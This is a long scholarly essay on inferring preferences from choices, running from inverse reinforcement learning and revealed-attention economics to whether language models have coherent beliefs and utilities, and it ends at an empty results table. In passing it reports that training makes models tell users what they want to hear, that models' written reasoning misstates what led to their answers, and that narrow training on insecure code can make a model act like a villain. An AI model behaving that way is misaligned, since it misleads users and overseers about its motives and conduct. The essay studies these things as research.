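An observer who assumed the man was rational would have trouble explaining why he did not go to the nearer doughnut shop. If the observer allows for temptation, the walk is evidence that the man values the café more. Evans and his co-authors showed people similar choices and found that they also explained them as systematic departures from the best plan. The method works because the observer decides in advance which biases to consider and treats impatience as a fault in the man's planning. Someone who thought the man simply valued having food at once would describe the same walk as a change in what he wanted.

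In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases from her behaviour instead of specifying them in advance. In one version, their program first uses her behaviour on tasks with known rewards, where any departure from the best behaviour reveals her planner. In another, it initially assumes that she is nearly optimal, then adjusts the planner and the reward together. Besides these assumptions, both versions require her biases to be the same in every task. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report that learning biases in this way is difficult without prior knowledge.

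### Options that nobody noticed

Economists have developed assumptions that require less knowledge of the planner. Suppose a shopper chooses between three laptops, *x*, *y* and *z*, as follows.

| Laptops on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| *x*, *y* and *z* | *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *y* |
| *x* and *z* | *z* |
| *y* and *z* | *y* |

No ranking fits these choices if she considers every laptop on offer. We would rank *y* first and *x* last if we looked only at the pairs.

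Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a different reading in *Revealed Attention* (2012). They assume that she picks the best of the options she notices, and that removing an option she had not noticed does not change which others she notices. When we remove *y* from the full set, her choice changes from *x* to *z*. She must therefore have noticed *y*, since otherwise she would have noticed the same laptops as before and chosen *x* again. She chose *x* despite noticing *y*, so she prefers *x* to *y*. Removing *z* instead changes her choice from *x* to *y*, so by the same argument she prefers *x* to *z*. Her favourite is therefore *x*, and she must have overlooked it in both pairs, since she chose the other laptop each time.

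The assumption about attention does not settle whether she prefers *y* or *z*, because she may have overlooked *z* when she chose *y*. It also cannot be tested with only three laptops. Only her choice from all three can reveal a preference, and that preference is always for the chosen laptop over another, so the inferred preferences never form a cycle. A fourth laptop, *w*, makes a cycle possible. Suppose she chose *x* from *x*, *y* and *z* but not after *y* was removed, and chose *y* from *w*, *x* and *y* but not after *x* was removed. She would then have to prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *x*.

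B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took a more cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The shopper never chooses *z* when she could have *y*, so *y* is better than *z*. Her choices contradict each other about *x*, so the rule does not rank *x*. Masatlioglu and his co-authors, by contrast, learn only about *x* from the same four choices.

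Bernheim and Rangel do not need to know how a person chooses, but they have to assume that a choice she never contradicts is a good guide to what is better for her. If she always chose *y* because she overlooked *x*, they would still rank *y* above *x*. They allow an observer to discard a choice if there is evidence, from something other than her choices, that it was a mistake.

### What response times add

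Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer used a different kind of evidence in *Time Will Tell* (2021). If we know nothing about the noise in someone's choices, the option she chooses more often may not be the one she values more on average. Suppose tea seems better to her than coffee by 1 unit of utility on 60% of occasions, and coffee seems better by 3 units on the other 40%. She chooses tea more often, but she values coffee more on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units.

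They assume that people decide faster when the difference between the options seems larger. The woman would then choose tea slowly and coffee quickly, which would give the observer a reason not to trust the frequencies. Suppose instead that, within any time limit, she chooses tea at least as often as coffee. Then, for any given amount, tea seems better by at least that much at least as often as coffee does. Tea's average utility must therefore be at least as high as coffee's, however the noise is distributed. This inference would fail if, for example, the button for tea were easier to reach.

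None of these methods can rule out that a person reliably chooses what she likes least. Such a person could also answer fastest when her preference was strongest, and her choices could be perfectly consistent. Each method assumes that she is trying to get what she wants, and weakens some other part of the assumption that she is rational.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. Its theoretical results show that this depends heavily on the kind of error in the model.

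In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate found that a model on which people always act optimally tolerates no error, while noisy rationality is much more tolerant. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still work out which behaviour is best for a person, provided that in every situation she takes the best action more often than any other. If he also wants to correctly rank all the worse behaviours, he can be wrong only about *β*. Both models fail if he is wrong about the effects of her actions or how much she discounts later rewards.

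Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the resulting errors can be. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if two functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two functions at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one.

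Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.90, meaning that she values a reward next year at 0.90 of the same reward now. Instead of a guaranteed 0.5 units of reward, she accepts an offer that gives her 1,000 units now and takes away 1,110 next year. To her the offer is worth 1,000 − 0.90 × 1,110 = 1 unit, so she has chosen correctly. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.91 values the offer at 1,000 − 0.91 × 1,110, or about −10 units. To explain her choice, he has to suppose that she gets more than 10 units of reward from something else about the offer.

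The error is large because two huge rewards almost cancel. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, the same mistake about discounting would shift the value by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis considers the worst case, so one pair of reward functions is enough to count against a model. An observer who could rule out rewards like these in advance might avoid the problem, but would have to be sure of not ruling out the true reward.

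Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved that a tiny difference between the assumed and the actual planner can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees. They then found a condition under which the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/*c* times the difference between the real and the assumed behaviour, where *c* measures how sharply the probability of the person's actions depends on the reward. The condition implies, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. They also gave a simple navigation problem in which this does not hold.

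Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated agents with biases and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it to make the observer's model gradually more like real human play. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurately the observer inferred the reward.

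Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error in a misleading way. If we multiply a reward function and its negative by a tiny number, the squared distance between them is almost zero, although they reward opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best. This assumption matters for the Lunar Lander result, where the observer knew that the player wanted to land on the pad and had to infer only its horizontal position. The observer never had to consider a player who wanted to crash. The experiment is good evidence that better models of people help when we already know most of what they want, but it does little to answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer knows nothing about what people want.

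### An AI that may misread the menu

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an assistant that recommends an option from a menu but may misunderstand what is on it. For example, a user might ask for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and get an article from a political science journal. The user wants to know whether the assistant's preferences match her own, but she cannot see how it understood her request.

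In one model, an assistant reads each menu as some set of options, possibly including ones that are not on it, and picks its favourite from that set. The only assumption is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the assistant's reading of it. Suppose the assistant recommends *y* from a small menu and *x* from a larger menu that contains the small one. It must have read *y* as available on the small menu, and therefore on the large one too. Since it recommended *x* from the large menu, it prefers *x* to *y*. Its recommendations fit the model exactly when the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

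The inferred ranking may still have gaps. In one example, the recommendations show that the assistant prefers *x* to *y*, but *z* could rank anywhere. All the assistant's recommendations could then suit a user whose preferences differ from its own.

Kops and Tsakas can recover the whole ranking if the assistant's only mistake is to swap labels. Suppose it reads *x* as *y*, *y* as *z*, and *z* as *x*. It then recommends *y* from a menu containing only *x*, and the other one-option menus reveal the other two swaps. When the assistant recommends *y* from a menu of *x* and *y*, the user knows that it was choosing between *y* and *z* and prefers *y* to *z*. The remaining pairs show in the same way that it ranks *x* above both.

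If we know only that the assistant always recommends something on the menu, we can't infer anything about its preferences, because on each menu it may have noticed only the option it recommended. If we add the original assumption about larger menus, we can recover the whole ranking, because the assistant must also recognise an option alongside others if it recognises that option when it is the only one on the menu.

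That assumption is stronger than it looks. Kops and Tsakas defend it as the least that training should achieve, but they don't test it on any AI system. It rules out the choices of the shopper with the laptops. She would take *x* if it were the only one in the shop, so she would have to notice it next to *y*. Choosing *y* would then show that she preferred *y* to *x*. But she would also take *y* on its own, so she would have to notice it among all three, and choosing *x* there would show that she preferred *x* to *y*. If an assistant made the same choices, Kops and Tsakas would have to reject their model for it, while Masatlioglu and his co-authors would conclude that it liked *x* best.

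## What is being interpreted when the agent is a language model

Kops and Tsakas assume that an AI assistant is one agent with one ranking of the options. We can't take this for granted if the assistant runs on a language model, because the same system can choose cautiously in one conversation and recklessly in the next, as if it were a different person.

### From scores to a choice

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, then updates each list through many layers of calculation that can include information from earlier tokens. It uses the final list for the last token to calculate a score for every token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

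Suppose a prompt offers a choice between A, tea, and B, coffee, and asks for one letter. If A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, the odds of A are 4 to 1. Scores determine the odds as values do in noisy rationality, but a score reflects anything that makes a letter likely to come next in the text, so A may score higher just because it is listed first. The person running the model can also divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of A rise to 16 to 1, so the model picks tea 94% of the time instead of 80%, even though the drinks and the network are the same.

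Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, divide training into two phases. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then adjust it to write answers that people rate highly. The second phase makes it more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear.

Many models also write out reasoning before they choose. This reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues, so a model may choose differently on two runs because it happened to write different arguments.

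### The network, the conversation and the character

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the most obvious candidate for the agent, the trained network that all users share. One of his reasons is that the network's behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any coherent description. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

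This leaves the single conversation, or the character that the model adopts in it. The character may be the helpful assistant that training produces by default, or one that the prompt describes. Suppose one prompt tells a model to answer as a keen walker, who would rather spend Saturday on a mountain than in a museum, and in a museum than at home. Another prompt makes it a homebody with the opposite ranking. Each character's choices are transitive. But if the walker answers the first two questions and the homebody answers the third, the pooled answers are

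mountain > museum > home > mountain.

If one of the two characters is picked at random to answer each question, the three answers form a cycle 25% of the time, as often as if each answer were a coin toss. If the same character answers all three questions, the answers never form a cycle. An observer who pooled many answers would find an even split on every pair and might conclude that the agent was indifferent, though neither character is.

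Attitudes can also differ between conversations with the same character. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about questions such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning from a model for each case and asked it for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in its answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict those that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning did.

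Different attitudes may therefore belong to different candidates. A model's knowledge that Paris is in France probably belongs to the network, a taste for mountains to the walker, and a suspicion about a player to one conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a conversation contains a lasting subject, because only the transcript and the shared network connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much richer information passes between steps. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. But the same network could recalculate all these numbers from the transcript, so they add no information to what the transcript and the network already contain. An interpreter can check whether the preferences she attributes early in a conversation predict later choices without settling this dispute.

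### The interpretationist case

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this kind of check in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). As Smolin and Wilder quote them, they define interpretationism as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This is close to Dennett's view. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?", stress that it doesn't require intelligence, consciousness or any particular internal state.

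This view favours attributing attitudes to models because doing so helps us predict what they will do. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian and later asks for a recipe, we can predict that the assistant will leave out meat by supposing that it remembers what she said and wants to help. We could not predict this from the network's billions of parameters without running it. Lederman and Mahowald also point out that a model can invent a name for something and go on using it to refer to that thing, whereas a photocopier's output has meaning only because someone wrote the original. They argue that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count this ability as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, which would explain it.

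Other theories of mind may give the same answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, including Fodor's. These agents are programs that store a model's observations and plans as English sentences and use them to decide what to do. The paper allows that a theory that ties beliefs to the inner workings of human minds might exclude them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation.

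According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman identify the agent by looking for the candidate whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. They also require that we not divide the system too finely. Otherwise, we could treat the source of each answer as a separate agent. Each agent would then be perfectly rational, but knowing its preferences would not help us predict anything. The same problem arises when we describe an option differently in every choice.

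Smolin and Wilder guard against a similar danger. They infer a number from some of a model's answers about a case, interpret it as a credence, and use it to predict the model's other answers. If they allowed any relation between the number and the answers, a single number could encode any behaviour, so they require that choices suited to a high credence become more likely as the number rises. This method predicts the answers of the most capable models much better than those of weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models believe anything.

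### Characters without an actor

One reason for scepticism is that a network trained to continue text could predict what a person with certain beliefs would write without having those beliefs. Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and further dialogue narrows them down.

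Suppose we ask a language model to think of an animal and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If we let it finish the game several times from the same point, it may name an otter once and a seal the next time. Both fit its earlier answers, and it need not have had either in mind when it gave them.

Its preferences may be just as unsettled. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue as the walker or the homebody, and each character answers according to its ranking 90% of the time. If the first answer is the mountain over the museum, a model that predicts text well should be 90% confident that the walker is speaking. The model will then choose the museum over home 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, compared with 50% in a new conversation. Answers within a conversation may therefore be consistent because later ones follow from earlier ones, as may have happened in Davidson's sessions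 with Carlsmith.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes the related view that we learn from a chatbot much as we learn from fiction. A novel can teach us about whaling even though its narrator never existed. However, we can't interact with a novel's narrator as we can with a chatbot. An interpretationist can also accept that a model plays roles and still attribute beliefs and desires to the character it plays.

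Beckmann and Butlin think the early role-play view made characters seem too fleeting. Training now makes the assistant the default character, and researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a more direct test, based on a theory from cognitive therapy that a core belief, such as that one is worthless, produces a person's reactions to many situations. The researchers trained a model only on immediate reactions that stem from one such belief, and the model acquired the belief itself. The belief remained when they gave the model another role, and it affected the model's behavior on unrelated tasks.

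This is hard to explain if each new role wipes out the last one. But the researchers had trained this belief into the network, so the result tells us little about a preference seen only in a model's answers to one set of questions. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, found that hiding the social setting in a prompt or altering the network's internal activity reliably changed the models' choices about how to share money, while telling a model to adopt a persona had less effect.

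*Do LLMs Have Desires?* raises doubts about whether such choices express desires at all. In its experiment, models changed the quality of their work when a prompt urged them to try harder, gave them a role or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when they had a chance to bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. This is evidence against desires by the interpretationist's own standard, since the reported preferences did not predict effort. But the models may not have believed that their work would affect the outcomes. As in the umbrella problem, either their beliefs or their desires could explain the behaviour.

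Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, concluding that a model may have intentions because its new names refer to things. Both arguments rely on a link between meaning and intention, so a neutral interpreter needs independent evidence about one or the other.

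### Chalmers's proposal to look inside

We could find out what an actor wants by observing her offstage, but a language model produces only text, and all of it may belong to some role. This is a reason to look for evidence inside the network, and Chalmers makes the case for doing so in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour to go on, with Lewis's, who may use all the physical facts, including what happens inside a network, as evidence of what it believes and wants.

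Researchers with a copy of a network know all its parameters and can record every number it calculates, whereas nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl. They can also return a conversation to an earlier point and offer a different pair of options. This removes part of the difficulty Elliott raises about learning how Karl ranks options he would never choose.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. Such a record requires much more than a list of active concepts, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may represent killing humans or not killing them, and may represent either as a goal or as a fact. Chalmers allows these attitudes to be much simpler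 than human ones, so that even a thermostat has a goal. Researchers can then study a system's attitudes without first deciding whether it has a mind.

He identifies what an internal state represents by using two principles found in many theories of mental content. The first concerns what the state carries information about, and the second concerns how the system uses it. An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates both. Researchers trained a network on the game, then trained a "probe", a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to tell whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile on that square.

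Similar evidence could help distinguish some explanations that fit the same choices. Suppose two models both take an umbrella, one because it treats rain as likely and the other because it treats getting wet as terrible. If raising some internal state makes a model take the umbrella, cancel a picnic and predict a wet pitch, the state probably represents the chance of rain. If we could convert that state to a probability, we could use the model's choices to work out how much it minds getting wet. Internal evidence could also show whether a model compares the options' outcomes or just recalls a stored answer to a familiar question.

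Converting the state to a number requires a further assumption. We might check how strong the state is for events with a known probability, such as drawing a red ball from an urn, but this works only if the network represents rain and red balls on the same scale. Desires are even harder to measure, because researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe. They know where the tiles are on an Othello board, but they have no independent knowledge of a model's goals.

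Internal evidence alone also cannot refute the suggestion that a model does whatever it likes least. Even if we found that the model calculates a quantity for each option and then takes the option with the highest value, someone could still call that quantity dislike. Chalmers would answer that part of desiring something is acting in ways one believes will bring it about. This is a good reason to reject the suggestion, but it comes from what we mean by "desire", not from evidence inside the network.

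Chalmers warns that a model's written reasoning often leaves out or misstates what led to an answer, although it seems easier to interpret because it already consists of sentences.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein also look inside models, because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. We can offer a model a dollar for a correct bet, but it can't receive the money and may not want it, so the usual methods of measuring credence fail. They propose four criteria for a belief-like state, and a state can meet each one more or less fully.

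| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly distinguishes true sentences from false ones, on subjects where the model should know the answer. |
| Coherence | Rewording a sentence does not change how the state marks it, negating it reverses the mark, and the marks fit together logically. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. |
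| Use | The model relies on the state in deciding what to write. |

A probe can be accurate on one set of sentences without detecting whether the model takes them to be true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect this. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", and the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found something other than truth that was correlated with it in the original sentences. Requiring a probe's outputs to be coherent does not solve the problem, because a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence can be almost as coherent as one that tracks whether the sentence is true.

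If a model represented truth uniformly across subjects, a state that tracked truth about cities could also show what the model believes about subjects where we don't know the answer. But Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a network could represent truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and expect the evidence to change as methods improve.

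They illustrate use with a model that chooses an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If we alter the state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then picks the newspaper, this suggests that it was relying on the state. For this test we have to observe the model's behaviour as well as have access to the network, which fits the claim in the title of *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. Smolin and Wilder similarly see behavioural tests as a way to specify what researchers should look for inside the network.

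Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the first two criteria are close to the two parts of Davidson's principle of charity. So even when we look inside a model, we still have to assume that a believer is largely right and largely consistent. But a network could fail these criteria, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no state met them, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

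Even if an internal state met all four criteria, we might still not know whose belief it is. Suppose a prompt tells a model to play a man who thinks the earth is flat, and the model's internal state represents "the earth is flat" as false while the character defends it. We should attribute the false belief to the character when predicting what he will say next, but rely on the internal state when predicting what the model will write once the role ends.

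## What tests of language models' preferences have found

Researchers who test language models' preferences mostly leave aside whether an attitude belongs to the network or to the character it plays. They give choices to the default assistant and treat its answers as those of one agent. Even with this shared approach, some report that large models have coherent utilities, while others report that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent.

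### Budget choices by GPT-3.5

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices, making 25 choices at a time. The choices concerned risk, time, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, the average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people score in comparable experiments. On budgets of this kind, 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP, so GPT-3.5 was not choosing at random.

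A simple habit could still produce such a score. A model that always spent half its money on each good, for example, would have an index of 1. Andrews adds that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, any set of choices that violates GARP includes a pair that violates it, so the test couldn't show whether the model would avoid the longer cycles that can occur without such a pair when there are more goods.

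Changing the age or gender in the prompt had little effect on the consistency scores, but changing the wording of the choice had a larger one. This sensitivity to wording is a reason to trust the models' preferences less than we would from their scores alone.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Budget tests only cover goods that come in amounts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead used 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each description. Since 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, a program selected the most informative pairs to ask about.

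They then fitted a utility model that allows for inconsistent answers. It assumes that the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose *a* over *b* 84% of the time, *b* over *c* 84% of the time, and *a* over *c* 98% of the time. Once we know the variances, the first two figures imply the third, which the model's answers could contradict.

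Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted comparisons not used in the fitting, and that the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each preference. As capability rose, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. They concluded that language models have value systems that emerge as the models grow.

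The utilities predicted comparisons held back from the fitting, which they could have failed to do. The result is therefore stronger than some philosophers suggest when they reply that we can easily fit utilities to almost any set of choices. A low rate of cycles, however, is weaker evidence of a sensible ranking than it seems. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into five equally common grades, always prefers the higher grade, and has an arbitrary but fixed preference between any two outcomes of the same grade. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all have the same grade. One triple in 25 meets this condition, and a quarter of those will be cyclic. The model would therefore have cycles in only 1% of all triples, even though it has no sensible ranking within a grade.

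The results that have alarmed the most people concern what the models value. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives *N* and fitted a utility of *a* × ln(*N*) + *b* for each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference in *b*. The rate is about ten when *d* is 2.3 and *a* is 1, and also when *d* is 0.23 and *a* is 0.1. A rate of ten could therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak one in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives.

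### Improving an outcome step by step

The five-grade model would do badly on questions about small improvements. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test of this kind in *Incoherent Values?*. They used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. For example, the versions of an outcome about a recession might range from a very deep recession to a very mild one. They then compared every version with the same 30 statements about other matters.

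The reasoning is a version of transitivity. If a model prefers the original outcome to some statement, and prefers the improved outcome to the original, it should not prefer the statement to the improved outcome. Ajayi and colleagues asked each question twenty times, ten in each order, and counted how often the model chose the outcome. Each pairing of an outcome with a statement gives a curve of seven percentages, which passes if it never falls. A curve running 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%, because that is lower than the fourth. Each model has 3,000 curves.

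An average of 59.5% of curves passed across 16 configurations. The table shows the six models tested both with and without written reasoning. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven levels.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
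| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning greatly improved the results of all three GPT-5.4 models, barely changed those of Opus and Nemotron, and worsened those of GLM-4.5. Model size had no consistent effect either. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but they did not test this.

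The share of curves with a significant trend falls for all six models when reasoning is on, which complicates the case for reasoning. A curve can pass without rising. If a model chooses the statement over every version of the outcome, its curve is seven zeros, which passes because it never falls. These choices are coherent if the statement really is better than all seven versions, but the comparison then tests very little, as when two budgets hardly overlap. For Opus with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed and 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% of curves passed without one. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models more often giving the same answer at every level.

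### How much noise could explain

Ajayi and colleagues compare these scores with the near-100% they would expect from a coherent model. That standard is right only if the model almost never slips. Suppose a perfectly coherent model ranks a statement above the three worst versions of an outcome and below the four best, but each answer has a small independent chance of being wrong. Its curves would pass this often:

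| Chance of a slip in each answer | Curves that never fall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% |
| 1 in 50 | 19% |

The test is this sensitive because the model's true rate of choosing the outcome is the same at neighbouring levels, so a single slip in favour of the worst version, with none for the next, makes the curve fall. Independent slips in only 1% of answers could explain a score as low as the 41.3% that GPT-5.4 got without reasoning.

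Whether they did depends on how often a model changes its answer to exactly the same prompt. The experiment used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable token, so repeated one-letter answers should nearly always agree. If they always did, the model could choose an outcome only 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, and every fall would be a real change of answer. But small differences in calculation can still change an answer at temperature 0, especially when the model reasons at length first. The ten repetitions in each order would show how often this happened, which would let us calculate the score of a coherent model whose answers varied equally often. Without that calculation, we cannot say how much of the shortfall is incoherence. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because some may repeat their answers more reliably than others.

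Two other measures confirm that the models were responding to the versions. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation in a model's choices. Knowing the level also helped predict choices the researchers had held back. These results rule out random choice, but we would expect them from both a coherent model that occasionally slips and a mildly incoherent one.

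Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on the protection of life and species. But noise does more damage where neighbouring versions are close in value, so it could affect some subjects more than others. The comparison also relies on very few outcomes. Of the 100, one concerned religion, three personal freedom, and four life and species.

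### When models write and check the test

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the seven versions of each outcome, and people reviewed them and had 35 sets revised. Ajayi and colleagues then kept the 100 of 146 outcomes whose versions GPT-5.5 ranked exactly as intended and that passed two further checks. "Better" in this test therefore partly means better according to Opus, which was also tested and scored highest. Writing the versions may have given Opus an advantage, but being related to GPT-5.5 did not obviously help the GPT-5.4 models, most of which scored below Opus, GLM and Nemotron.

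The researchers guarded against this problem by asking the tested models to compare the seven versions directly. On average, the models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time, so most failures cannot be due to a model having quite different values from Opus. But even a model that agrees 99% of the time gives about 0.4 unexpected answers per outcome, because each outcome has 21 pairs of versions and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. If the model really prefers the fifth version to the sixth, some of its curves should fall at that point. Scoring each model against its own ranking would avoid counting this as incoherence.

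We cannot tell from direct comparisons how noisy the other answers were. Opus and GPT-5.4 without reasoning agreed with the intended order about equally often, 98.8% and 99.0% of the time, but 76.0% of Opus's curves passed and only 41.3% of GPT-5.4's did. The gap in pass rates must come from something that appears only when models compare different kinds of outcome. It could be incoherence, less repeatable answers, or a larger number of flat curves from Opus.

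### Token scores as utilities

Researchers who can read a model's token scores can calculate its choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this for seven open models and relied mostly on repeated answers for five commercial ones. All twelve models chose between investments without writing out any reasoning. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary.

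Sampling a token from a language model's probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to each token's utility and choosing the token with the highest total. Each token's score *u* serves as its utility, and the noise is *τ* times a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, where *τ* is the temperature. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula for people's choices in the 1970s. Economists have to infer the utilities from those choices, but anyone with access to the model can read them directly.

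This equivalence does not show that the scores are preferences, because it holds for every token a language model produces. If "Paris" scores higher than "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", then "Paris" has a higher utility by the same proof, but nobody would conclude that the model wants Paris to be the capital. The scores within a single prompt also cannot be intransitive, since they are just numbers. As Buchanan and Foster recognise, we learn something about preferences only by checking whether the scores are consistent across different prompts.

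The table gives some of their results, on scales where 1 is perfect. Dominance requires a model to favour an investment with a higher return and less risk. For identical options, a model should be equally likely to pick A or B. The last column shows the effect of adding a third option that has a lower return and more risk than the other two, which should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other.

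| Model | Dominance | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
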